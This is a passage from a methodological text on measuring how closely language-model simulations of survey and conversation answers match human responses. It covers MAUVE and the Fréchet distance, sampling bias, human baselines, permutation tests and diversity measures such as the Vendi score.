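MAUVE can detect a difference in shape that the Fréchet distance misses. In the earlier example of a public split evenly between −1 and +1, a simulator whose answers followed a bell curve had a Fréchet distance of 0. If the answers are divided into three clusters at −0.5 and +0.5, the clusters hold 50%, 0% and 50% of the human answers, and about 31%, 38% and 31% of the simulated ones. MAUVE is then about 0.44, well below 1, because many simulated answers fall in the middle cluster, which contains no human answers.

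The 2021 paper based its case against the Fréchet distance on how scores change with text length. Texts by GPT-2 tend to wander off topic as they get longer, so a good measure should show them moving away from human writing. MAUVE did, but the Fréchet distance improved with length for all four sizes of GPT-2 under nucleus sampling, and for the largest under ancestral sampling. Pillutla and colleagues concluded that the Fréchet distance was unsuitable for evaluating text.

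Their later results, from 2023, make this conclusion look too strong. The Fréchet distance and MAUVE ranked the GPT-2 systems almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The two measures also had identical worst-case correlations with the human ratings on all three questions. The choice of measure therefore made almost no difference when picking the better of two GPT-2 systems.

The Gaussian assumption doesn't seem to explain the failure on length. Pillutla and colleagues also computed the squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the samples without fitting Gaussians, and it improved with length too. A version of MAUVE that fitted Gaussians showed the expected decline. The Wasserstein distance also behaved as expected when they computed it between cluster centres instead of individual texts. They suggest that clustering stabilises the estimate.

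Another possible explanation is scale. The distances between individual texts were around 1,500, while those between clusters were around 0.1. Two vectors of length 1 can't have a squared distance above 4, so the researchers can't have scaled the vectors for individual texts to length 1. If the size of the vectors changes with text length, the Fréchet distance will change even when the two sets overlap no better than before.

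A difference in length can also lower MAUVE sharply, even when length isn't the property of interest. *GEMCo* (2026), which develops a substitute for confidential counselling conversations, splits real messages at their median length and compares the short half with the long half. The MAUVE score is only 0.06, although all the messages come from the same collection. This is an extreme test, because the two halves barely overlap in length and probably differ in content too. Still, a model that gives every kind of human answer, but in longer sentences, could get a low score without having collapsed. Length may also explain part of MAUVE's sharp fall in the court-case experiment described earlier, where the artificial cases were much shorter than the real ones.

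### The dispute over why MAUVE works

Pimentel and colleagues argue that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons". Its inventors had credited MAUVE's success to the new divergence, the area under the curve. In theory this divergence compares distributions over texts, but the program compares distributions over clusters, so Pimentel and colleagues tested whether the cluster version approximates the text version well. They estimated the probability of each GPT-2 text in two ways, from the share of texts in its cluster and from a simple model of five-word sequences, and compared both estimates with the probability GPT-2 assigned. The estimates from word sequences correlated strongly with GPT-2's probabilities, while those from clusters correlated negatively.

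Pimentel and colleagues then computed five divergences, including both directions of KL, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence and MAUVE's area, once from the word-sequence models and once from the clusters. They used the same eight GPT-2 combinations and human ratings as the original study. All five divergences agreed better with the raters when computed from clusters, and KL(Q ‖ P) and the JS divergence did slightly better than the area. They concluded that MAUVE works well because of the clusters and doesn't need its new divergence.

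The negative correlation is less of a problem for simulation than it sounds, because a survey researcher wants to know how common each kind of answer is, and a cluster's share estimates that. The probability of an exact text doesn't measure this, because it falls with every added token, so a long, ordinary answer can be far less probable than a short, odd one.

In their reply, Pillutla and colleagues kept the embeddings and replaced the clustering. One alternative estimates the ratio of the two distributions at each text from the proportions of human and model texts among its nearest neighbours. Another trains a classifier to separate human from model texts and converts its odds into the same ratio. They also tried smoothed density estimates and Gaussian fits. With suitable settings, all of these produced rankings that correlated with ordinary MAUVE's at 0.95 or more, and their worst-case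 correlations with the human-likeness ratings were at least 0.857. When they instead removed the embeddings and used the probabilities that language models assign to whole texts, the correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.371. They concluded that MAUVE's success depends on the embedding rather than the clustering.

The experiments support this reply. Pimentel and colleagues introduced embeddings and clustering together when they replaced word sequences with clusters of embeddings, so their comparison doesn't show which one helped. Pillutla and colleagues changed one at a time. But clustering has practical advantages. Like the Gaussian fits, the methods based on neighbours and densities worked only after the number of dimensions was drastically reduced. Clustering was also much less sensitive to its settings.

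The two groups' results agree about the area itself. In the 2023 comparison, the JS divergence had the same correlations with the ratings as MAUVE's area. Another summary of the curve, the average of the divergences over all values of λ, correlated better with the human-likeness ratings than the area did (0.929 against 0.857). That advantage could be chance, since there were only eight combinations, but nothing suggests that the area is needed to rank models well. A researcher who reports the two directions separately therefore loses little and can see whether the problem is coverage.

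Later work confirms that the encoder strongly affects the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that MAUVE with GPT-2 vectors can miss errors that aren't near the end of a text, and lists no such problem for RoBERTa vectors. Kornhardt and colleagues reproduced the failure by replacing tokens at the beginning of texts. Averaging the vectors of all tokens fixed this, but the score then reached its limit at low levels of damage and couldn't distinguish moderate from severe damage.

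Some popular sentence encoders have the opposite weakness. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a paper on generating artificial text while protecting privacy, points out that the encoders in earlier studies cut off texts after 75 to 256 tokens by default, so those studies' MAUVE scores reflect only the beginning of longer texts. It also scores one artificial dataset with several encoders, and the older, weaker ones give higher scores than Qwen3-Embedding-4B. This fits the earlier point that an encoder can hide differences between two sets. But a lower score doesn't prove that an encoder is better, because the encoder may be responding to a difference the researcher doesn't care about, such as length.

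MAUVE scores can differ greatly between encoders, even when the encoders rank models almost identically, as GPT-2 and RoBERTa do. For the smallest GPT-2 with ancestral sampling, Pillutla and colleagues obtained 0.59 with GPT-2 vectors and 0.17 with RoBERTa's. *ELF*'s best score was 0.83 with ModernBERT, while the largest GPT-2 scored 0.94 with GPT-2 vectors. Because the encoders differ, the lower score doesn't mean that *ELF*'s text is further from human writing.

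## Sample size, human baselines and uncertainty

A MAUVE score or Fréchet distance means little without a human baseline, even if the encoder is known. A simulator that scores 0.6 on MAUVE has done nearly as well as possible if two samples of human answers score 0.65 against each other, but badly if they score 0.95. The score between two human samples depends partly on sample size, because chance differences between samples affect both measures, as well as real ones.

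### Why small samples inflate the Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance requires an estimate of each set's covariance matrix. For embeddings with 1,024 dimensions, this matrix has 524,800 separate entries, while 500 responses supply only 512,000 numbers. The 500 points can also vary in at most 499 directions, so the estimate shows no spread in the other 525. A second sample from the same population lacks spread in different directions, so the two samples look different.

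We can calculate this error for a simple case. Suppose human answers follow a Gaussian with the same variance in all 1,024 dimensions and a total variance of 1. The table gives the approximate distances from a sample of human answers to a second human sample and to a simulator with the right mean but half the standard deviation.

| Responses in each set | Second human sample | Simulator with half the spread |
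|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 |

With 500 responses, the collapsed simulator gets a lower distance than real people do. If a simulator keeps a fraction r of the human standard deviation, the spread term is 1 + r² − 2rs, where s is the measured overlap between two equally varied samples. The true value of s is 1, but with 500 responses the estimate is about 0.56. The distance is smallest when r equals s, so a simulator that has lost almost half the human spread scores best. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which usually makes the error smaller than in this example. The error still affects published comparisons such as Franca and Tong's, which used 1,024 samples and GPT-2 Large vectors with 1,280 dimensions.

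Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derived the general form of the bias. If FID(N) is the average score with N generated samples, then

FID(N) ≈ FID(∞) + K/N

Sample means and covariances are right on average, but the distance is a curved function of them, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The constant K depends on the generator, so using the same N for every generator doesn't make the comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth trained two image generators with the same architecture, and which one scored better depended on N.

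They conclude that no comparison at a finite sample size is reliable. This is too strong when the gap between two generators is much larger than any plausible bias, but the bias is a serious problem when results are close. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the bias, because every run has the same bias. One generator's FID with 50,000 images had a standard deviation of only 0.06 across 50 runs.

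Chong and Forsyth correct for this by computing the FID at 15 sample sizes, plotting the results against 1/N, and extending a straight line to 1/N = 0. This is less useful for surveys. The plot is straight only when N is large. In the example above, a line through 0 and the human distance at 5,000 responses would predict about 1.03 at 500, but the actual distance is 0.88. Chong and Forsyth also varied only the number of generated images and held the real ones fixed. A survey researcher can generate as many model answers as needed but has few human answers, and the extrapolation doesn't remove the error that comes from having so few.

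*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2024) recommends replacing the Fréchet distance for images with the maximum mean discrepancy, which has an unbiased estimator. Estimates of the discrepancy still vary by chance when samples are small, so they also need a human baseline.

### Choosing the number of clusters for MAUVE

MAUVE's errors pull in opposite directions. With too few clusters, different kinds of answer end up together and the sets look more alike than they are. With too many, each cluster holds only a few answers, and chance determines much of the difference between the sets. Pillutla and colleagues proved a bound for a close relative of MAUVE, the average of the divergences over all values of λ. With k clusters and n texts in each set, the expected error is at most a constant times

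(√(k/n) + k/n) · log n + 1/k

The first part is sampling error, which grows with k. The last term, 1/k, is the detail lost by clustering, and k-means may not find a division into clusters as good as this term assumes. Ignoring the logarithm, the two parts balance when k grows in proportion to the cube root of n, so eight times as many answers justify twice as many clusters.

We can't use the bound to choose k for a particular survey, because its constant is unknown. The cube root of 5,000 is about 17, yet Pillutla and colleagues use 500 clusters for 5,000 texts. They justify large values of k by showing that sampling error grows more slowly when a few clusters hold most of the texts and many hold very few.

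Even two samples from the same population differ by chance. As a standard approximation, if each has n answers sorted into k clusters, their divergence from the mixture at λ = ½ averages about (k − 1)/(4n), provided that clusters aren't nearly empty. For 500 clusters and 5,000 texts per set, this is 0.025, which corresponds to a MAUVE score of about 0.97. Two sets of 150 answers would also score about 0.97 with 15 clusters, but only about 0.89 with 30.

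Empty clusters add to the problem, since a kind of answer can be missing from a small sample without being missing from the population. Pillutla and colleagues now add ½ to every count by default, so a cluster's share becomes

(count + ½) / (n + k/2)

This table shows the effect on GPT-2 text. There are 1,000 shares in each comparison, 500 for people and 500 for the model.

| GPT-2 text | Empty shares | MAUVE, no smoothing | MAUVE, smoothed |
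|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, nucleus sampling | 23 | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| Largest model, ancestral sampling | 28 | 0.882 | 0.908 |
| Medium model, ancestral sampling | 77 | 0.373 | 0.446 |
| Largest model, greedy decoding | 288 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

Smoothing raised every score because it moves both sets towards equal shares. It didn't change the systems' ranking, but a smoothed score from one study can't be compared with an unsmoothed score from another.

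Pillutla and colleagues warn that MAUVE is too favourable when samples are small and usually falls as they grow, while *GEMCo* reports that it rises. Different settings may explain the disagreement. *GEMCo* always used 25 clusters, so larger samples reduced the chance variation in each cluster. If a researcher instead increases the number of clusters along with the sample size, the finer clusters can reveal differences that coarser ones hid. Heavy smoothing can also make small samples look alike.

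Pillutla and colleagues recommend computing MAUVE on at least 1,000 texts per set, and on more when the difference is subtle. They also advise comparing models' scores rather than interpreting one score alone, and reporting the standard deviation over several runs.

### A human baseline from split halves

The most direct way to interpret a score is to compute the same score between two sets of human answers under the same conditions. *GEMCo* did this with 124 real e-mail counselling conversations. At 325 points where a counsellor had replied, the researchers collected replies from an off-the-shelf Mistral model and from the same model fine-tuned on their substitute conversations.

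They then split the conversations at random into two halves, each with 62 conversations and about 162 replies. They compared the counsellors' replies in the first half with three sets from the second half: the counsellors' own replies, the fine-tuned model's and the off-the-shelf model's. All three comparisons used the same embeddings, 25 clusters and the same random seed. The matched scores are means and standard deviations over 50 splits.

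| Compared with human replies | Matched halves, about 162 replies each | All 325 replies on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Other human replies | 0.818 ± 0.074 | no second human set |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.742 ± 0.092 | 0.907 |
| Off-the-shelf model | 0.214 ± 0.056 | 0.254 |

The fine-tuned model's score of 0.907 is higher than the human baseline of 0.818, but this doesn't show that the model was more human than the counsellors. The higher score was calculated from twice as many replies with the same number of clusters, so chance variation lowered it less. The model and the counsellors also answered the same clients at the same points, so their subjects matched, while the two sets of human replies used for the baseline answered different clients. A proper baseline for 0.907 would require another 325 human replies.

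The approximation above gives a score of about 0.93 for two sets of 162 unrelated replies in 25 clusters. The real baseline is lower, probably because replies within a conversation share a client, a counsellor and a subject, and so tend to fall into the same clusters. This is why the researchers split the data by conversation. Splitting it by reply would have put parts of the same conversation in both sets and made the baseline too high.

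The off-the-shelf model clearly falls short of the baseline. The fine-tuned model is within about one standard deviation of it, but this doesn't show that its replies are as good or as varied as the counsellors'. The standard deviations measure variation across splits of the same 124 conversations, not uncertainty about new ones. When another language model judged pairs of replies, it preferred the counsellor's to the fine-tuned model's by 68 to 32.

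A baseline made by splitting the real data in half can also be too lenient. *GEMCo* compared the emotions that clients expressed in 86 substitute conversations and the 124 real ones, using 28 categories. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.0087, at the 95th percentile of the divergences between halves of the real data. Those halves had 62 conversations each, so they differed more by chance than sets of 86 and 124 would. When the researchers drew sets of 86 and 124 from the real conversations, the 95th percentile fell to 0.0057, so the observed divergence was clearly larger than expected by chance.

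### Intervals and permutation tests

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result might change with different respondents. The researcher draws people from the original sample with replacement, recomputes the result, repeats this many times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Each draw must keep all the data from a person or conversation together. Passages from one conversation are related, so *GEMCo* resampled whole conversations, repeating this 10,000 times for its divergences.

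Even a weak correlation between passages from the same person matters when each person contributes many of them. If each person contributes m passages with a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *GEMCo* measured a correlation of 0.033 for counselling strategies. With 100 passages per conversation, the factor would be about 4.3, so 1,000 passages would carry as much information as about 230 independent ones. Similarly, ten model answers for each of 30 personas aren't equivalent to one answer for each of 300.

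Bootstrap samples usually score worse than the original sample on both MAUVE and the Fréchet distance, because each one repeats some people and leaves out about 37% of them, which adds a second layer of sampling error. A bootstrap interval around a single score can therefore be shifted too far towards worse scores. Intervals for the difference between two simulators are less affected, because much of the extra error cancels.

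A permutation test checks whether the human and simulated answers could have come from the same distribution. Chan and colleagues pooled the human and model captions for an image, divided them into two groups in every possible way, and computed the score for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a score at least as extreme as the score for the original division into human and model captions.

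Such a test can't find a significant difference when there are very few answers. Chan and colleagues report that standard measures found no significant difference between people and models when each model supplied one caption. But there are only five ways to split one model caption and four human ones into groups of those sizes, so the p-value can't be below 0.2. In their video experiment, which had 19 human captions, it couldn't be below 0.05. The lack of a significant result therefore isn't evidence against the measures.

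They also tried MAUVE with five model and five human captions per image. The p-values were far from significant, which they attributed to clustering so few points. They estimated that the full calculation could take several years. For larger samples, it is much faster to embed and cluster the captions once, then repeatedly shuffle the labels "human" and "model" and recount. This works because MAUVE clusters both sets together. About 1,000 random shuffles are usually enough.

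A small p-value shows only that a difference exists. With enough answers, almost any simulator will differ significantly from humans, so the size of its gap from the human baseline matters more than the p-value.

### What to hold fixed

When comparing simulators, researchers should use the same human answers, encoder, number of answers, number of clusters k, smoothing, and scaling constant c. In the earlier four-cluster example, lowering c from 5 to 1 would raise the precision coordinate at λ = ½ from 0.36 to 0.81 without any change in the answers.

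The same maximum length should apply to every set of responses. Because matching lengths can hide a real fault in the simulated answers, researchers should report the ordinary score first, then a second score against human answers selected to have the same lengths as the simulated ones. *GEMCo* used this check on its role-played conversations, which scored only 0.195 against the real ones before length matching and 0.196 after, so length didn't explain the low score.

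### A protocol for 300 human answers

Suppose a researcher has 300 people's answers to one open question and wants to test two simulators. Each simulator answers once for every respondent's persona.

1. Choose the settings before looking at any scores. Embed the answers without the question. For MAUVE, use 15 clusters, c = 5 and add-½ smoothing, and cluster all 900 answers together once. Halves of 150 then average ten answers per cluster, the same ratio as 5,000 texts in 500 clusters. For the Fréchet distance, reduce the embeddings to about 20 dimensions. If the variance is evenly spread, two human halves will then differ by about 8% of the human variance.

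2. Split the respondents at random into two halves of 150. Compare the first half's human answers with the second half's, then with each simulator's answers for the people in the second half. This way, no simulated answer meets the answer of the person it imitates. Repeat with 200 splits and record the gap between baseline and simulator in each.

3. Check that the scores can detect a known fault. In the second human half, replace 75 randomly chosen answers with copies of one common answer, and see whether the scores get worse than nearly all the baseline scores. Then try milder faults, such as removing one theme.

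4. Run a permutation test on all 300 respondents. Each has one human and one simulated answer, so swap the two labels at random within each pair. Do this 999 times, count how often the score is at least as bad as the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,000.

5. Repeat the analysis with 10 and 30 clusters and with a second encoder. Report all settings, the baseline and the gaps, along with MAUVE's coverage and precision coordinates, the two terms of the Fréchet distance and the ratio of simulated to human variance.

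By the earlier approximation, the human baseline for MAUVE should average about 0.97, with 95% of splits above 0.92. A simulator that scored 0.60 would clearly differ from people. A score of 0.95 would be within the range expected by chance, but the simulator could still have lost a minority view.

Suppose 6% of people give a kind of answer that the simulator never gives, and that these answers form their own cluster. With 150 answers on each side, the omission adds about 0.021 to the average divergence at λ = ½, while chance alone contributes about 0.023. A permutation test with samples of this size would detect the loss only a little more than half the time. A researcher who had named that kind of answer in advance could count it instead, and finding nine in the human sample and none in the simulated one would give a p-value of about 0.003.

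## What one score cannot separate, and the measures that can

A score clearly worse than the human baseline shows that simulated answers differ from people's, but not how. A good score can also mislead, because a model can give the same answer to a question every time and still match the human baseline on both Fréchet distance and MAUVE. Other measures detect most of these faults, and many need no extra data.

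### Too narrow, too broad or in a different style

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which MAUVE doesn't distinguish missing variety from unwanted variety. The reference set contained news articles about world affairs and sport. One imitation contained only world news, and another covered world news, sport, business and science evenly. MAUVE gave the two almost the same score.

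If each topic forms one cluster, the two MAUVE scores must be identical. The first imitation covers half of the reference's topics, and the reference covers half of the second imitation's, so the two MAUVE curves are mirror images with the same area.

Le Bronnec and colleagues instead compare the regions that the two sets of embeddings occupy. They draw a ball around each human text that just reaches its fourth-nearest human neighbour, and these balls together form the human region. They build the model's region the same way from the model's texts. Precision is the share of model texts inside the human region, and recall is the share of human texts inside the model's region. In the ideal case, the world-news imitation would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the four-topic imitation would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

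On generated biographies, precision correlated with MAUVE, while recall correlated with measures of how varied the wording was. MAUVE may therefore have reflected quality more than diversity on that task.

This kind of recall ignores how often the model gives each kind of answer. The earlier model, which gave one of four kinds 85% of the time, still gave the other three occasionally. With enough samples, its region covers all four, so its recall can be perfect despite the collapse. Outliers are another problem, because a text far from its neighbours gets a very large ball. The scores also stabilised only at about 3,000 texts per set, far more than most surveys of open answers provide.

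The two KL divergences between cluster shares do reflect frequency. In the same example, KL(P ‖ Q), which measures coverage, is 0.90, and KL(Q ‖ P), which measures precision, is 0.80. Both are high because the shares must add up to 1.

Mehri and colleagues report both directions of the KL divergence for their 24 simulators, and the two differ by less than 0.04 in all but one of 48 comparisons. Smoothing may have hidden larger differences. A JS divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences, yet all their published JS values do. Strongly smoothing the shares before calculating KL would explain this and would also bring the two directions closer together. Separating the directions was more informative for one narrower aspect of behaviour, the type of act each message performs, such as informing or requesting. On coding tasks, coverage failure tended to be the larger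 of the two for this aspect.

Neither split shows whether a difference lies in what people write about or in how they write. A researcher can check by computing the score twice, once with an encoder trained on meaning and once with one trained on style. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found that a style encoder couldn't detect differences in topic variety. A more direct check is to read the answers in the clusters most dominated by either real or simulated users. Mehri and colleagues sort clusters by whether real users, simulated users or neither dominate, then list the terms that distinguish each group.

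### Collapse that pooling hides

Suppose a survey has two questions, each with the possible answers A and B.

| | First question | Second question | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B |
| Model | 100% A | 100% B | 50% A, 50% B |

The pooled answers from people and the model have the same distribution, so apart from sampling error MAUVE is 1 and the Fréchet distance is 0. Yet the model gives only one answer to each question. If A counts as 0 and B as 1, both sets of answers have a total variance of 0.25, but all of the variance is within questions for people and between questions for the model.

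Kang and colleagues compute MAUVE from one reply per conversation, so their scores can hide the same fault. A model that always gave the same reply to a given conversation could still score well if its replies to different conversations varied enough. Kang and colleagues therefore also measure the variety among a model's eight replies to each conversation and average the results.

A chat log contains only one human reply at each point in a conversation, so it can't show how much human replies would vary there. The comparison therefore shows that base models vary more than instruction-tuned ones, but not whether they vary as much as people. Surveys are better suited to measuring human variety because many people answer the same question. If each prompt also contains a persona, researchers can group respondents who share the persona's attributes.

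For small groups, Chan and colleagues propose a measure that needs only a distance between two texts. It forms triangles from two answers in one set and one answer in the other. If both sets come from the same distribution, the side joining the two answers from the same set is equally likely to be the shortest, middle or longest. The measure adds up how far the observed share of each outcome is from one third. On video captions, it needed fewer captions to detect differences between people and models than a plain average of the same text distance did. Counting triangles with two model answers separately from those with two human answers would also reveal narrowing, since a collapsed model's answers are closer to each other than to people's.

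### Four measures of within-prompt diversity

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "I trust judges" and "I trust police" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. The measure tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common phrases recur, so the sets being compared need to be similar in size.

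Self-BLEU calculates how many of an answer's short word sequences also appear in the other answers, and averages this over the set. A higher score means less diversity. Both measures compare only wording, so they treat "hype" and "overrated" as completely different answers. Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that a model producing random words would get a perfect Self-BLEU score.

Mean pairwise similarity is the similarity between the embeddings of two answers, averaged over pairs of answers. It can be high for answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing, but it is hard to interpret as an amount of variety.

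Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, offer a measure that behaves more like a count. Let K be the table of similarities between all n answers, with a 1 wherever an answer meets itself. Divide K by n, and let λ₁ to λₙ be the eigenvalues of the result. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they work like the shares of n independent kinds of answer. The Vendi score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ), summed over i

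If all n answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two answers are at all similar, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Between these extremes, the score is an effective number of different answers.

The next table shows both embedding measures for sets of 100 answers, with mean similarity subtracted from 1 so that higher means more diverse. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The last two rows use the invented counts from the earlier question about what AI means.

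| Set of answers | 1 − mean similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Two kinds, equally common | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ten kinds, equally common | 0.90 | 10 |
| Twenty kinds, equally common | 0.95 | 20 |
| People's answers about AI | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| Model's answers about AI | 0.55 | 2.4 |

Doubling the number of kinds from ten to twenty barely changes the average distance, a weakness that Friedman and Dieng point out. Percentage losses in average distance are hard to interpret for the same reason. Karouzos and colleagues found a 62% loss when Olmo 3 Think was fine-tuned. In this table's idealised setting, a 62% loss from 0.90 would leave the equivalent of about one and a half kinds out of ten.

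Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how closely related the topics were, then scored each measure on how well it ranked the sets by diversity. Graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score reached 0.77, and mean pairwise distance did worse than both. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. That may be too strict, since it did reasonably well on the number and evenness of topics with one of the larger encoders. Their sets were also much bigger than a typical collection of answers to one prompt.

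The Vendi score also depends on the encoder, because many encoders give even unrelated texts some similarity. If every pair among 100 answers has a similarity of 0.5, the score is about 19, whereas it would be 100 if every pair had a similarity of zero. A Vendi score should therefore be compared with the score for the same number of human answers, computed with the same encoder.

### More variety doesn't mean more human answers

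Raising the temperature is an easy way to increase diversity. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, tested whether it also makes answers more like people's. They gave three models 490 cue words and asked for the first words that came to mind, 100 times per cue. They compared the first word of each reply with the first words that about 100 people gave for the same cue.

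Typicality in this table measures how common the answers are among people. It is 0 for an answer as common as the average distinct human answer to the same cue, and 1 for an answer one standard deviation more common.

| Respondent | Temperature | Different answers per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | none | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
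| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At temperature 2, Mistral gave nearly as many different answers per cue as people did, but its answers were far less typical. Temperature hardly changed Qwen's answers. At temperature 1, it answered "beach" with "sand" every time, whereas 47% of people gave that answer. Pooling the cues would again have been misleading, because Mistral at temperature 2 gave more different answers than people over all cues (9,749 against 9,175), even though it gave fewer per cue. These are small, old models, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

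Higher temperature can also fail to add much variety. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 990 human ideas covered 28 categories. The same number of model ideas covered 22 categories at temperature 1 and 23 at 1.5. At temperature 2, the output was often too garbled to categorise.

On rating scales, changing the temperature changes the average as well as the spread. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) explains that flattening the probabilities tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.30 and 0.60. Doubling the temperature lowers the average rating from 4.46 to 3.96. If the original average was right, the ratings are now more varied but their average is wrong.

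Raising the temperature sometimes helps. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated experiments on business decisions with a model, and in one of them a higher temperature brought the model's choices closer to the wide range of people's choices. This was probably because people in that experiment chose many of the options that the model had rarely chosen. In free text, a higher temperature can also produce nonsense, because nonsense is among the continuations a model rarely chooses.

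A diversity score can't distinguish these cases because it is computed only from the model's answers. A model can match the human Vendi score with answers that no person gives, because ten kinds of such answers count as much as ten kinds that people do give. The Fréchet distance and MAUVE compare the model's answers with human ones, so they can get worse when the extra variety doesn't resemble the variety in human answers. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced the Vendi score, recommend using it alongside a measure of quality.

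### Kernel distances and classifiers

The maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance mentioned earlier as a replacement for the Fréchet distance, compares average similarities:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of two human answers, y and y′ are those of two simulated answers, and E is the average over such pairs. The kernel k measures similarity and is often exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The three terms give the average similarity among people's answers, among the model's answers, and between the two sets. Reporting them separately helps detect response collapse, because a collapsed model's answers are more similar to one another than people's are.

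This distance needs no clusters and doesn't assume a Gaussian shape. The earlier bell-curve simulator of a polarised public had a Fréchet distance of 0, but its MMD² is 0.044 with σ = 1. With σ = 10, MMD² falls below 10⁻⁸, so a poor choice of σ can hide the difference. Chan and colleagues, who used a kernel distance with BERT embeddings for captions, also warn that the encoder and the kernel affect the score in complex ways. On their data, the kernel distance took 13 minutes, compared with 39 for the Fréchet distance and 295 for MAUVE.

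In a classifier two-sample test, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), the researcher trains a program on some of the answers to tell human from simulated ones, then measures its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers of human and simulated answers, 50% accuracy means the program does no better than guessing. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) uses this design with a BERT classifier and social media replies.

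The highest accuracy that any classifier could reach is

½ + ¼ · Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|, summed over all kinds of answer j

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of people and of the model that give answer j. For the model that gives one of four kinds 85% of the time, this is 80%. For the pooled A and B answers it is 50%, so no classifier could detect the collapse. If the classifier also sees which question each answer belongs to, the limit rises to 75%. Kang and colleagues suggest training a classifier on whole sets of responses, which would let it use repetition as evidence.

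Low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is poor. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that a developer can get a flattering result by putting too little work into the classifier. The guide notes that accuracy can also stay very high for models that otherwise seem good. A single consistent habit, such as never making a typo, could be enough for a classifier to identify simulated users. Mehri and colleagues' classifiers separated real from simulated users with 91 to 99.6% accuracy. This shows that the two groups differ, but not that the simulators lack variety. The difference in assistants mentioned earlier may also have made the task easier.

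Classifiers are also harder to use with small surveys because, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out, the answers used for training can't be used for the test. With 300 human and 300 simulated answers, and a fifth of them held back for testing, accuracy must exceed about 57.5% to be significant at the 5% level. If a simulator omits a view held by 6% of people but is otherwise perfect, a classifier can reach at most 53%. A classifier is more useful for finding out how the two sets differ, since *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that its predictions show where the differences are.

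### Who gave which answer

Shuffling the simulated answers among respondents doesn't change the Fréchet distance or MAUVE, because the mean, covariance and cluster counts don't depend on who gave each answer. A simulator could therefore swap conservatives' and liberals' answers and still get a perfect score. Kernel distances, and classifiers that see only the answers, can't detect the swap either.

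In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had language models answer tick-all-that-apply questions as 500 respondents, each described by four demographic attributes, and compared the share ticking each option with the published survey. The average error was 12.39 percentage points. When the same models estimated the population's shares directly from the question, without personas, the average error was 6.27 points, and it was lower in all nine comparisons. Since the models came closer to the survey's totals without simulating any respondents, matching those totals isn't evidence that a model simulates individuals.

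Asking each persona how likely it was to tick each option gave an average error of 5.34 points, after an adjustment for one question that limited the number of choices. This method beat direct estimation in four of the nine comparisons. But for three demographic groups without published results, neither approach did better on average than repeating the national figures.

Average error also hides a model's failure to cover every option, because leaving out a rare one adds little to the error. In 66 of 128 pairings of a model with an option, no simulated respondent ticked the option. Two of five models produced no respondent who had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real people. The 500 simulated respondents shared only 57 to 120 different prompts, and answers to the same prompt were almost identical.

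Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels, though the results count against the usual way of validating them. The questions were closed-ended, so the study doesn't test the Fréchet distance or MAUVE on free text. Its argument still applies to both measures, because they compare the overall distributions of responses without matching individuals.

A researcher can test individual simulation by comparing each simulated answer with the answer of the person it imitates and with the answers of randomly chosen other people. If the simulated answers are no closer to those of the people they imitate, the personas have added no information about those individuals. People don't always give the same answer twice, so perfect agreement isn't a reasonable target.

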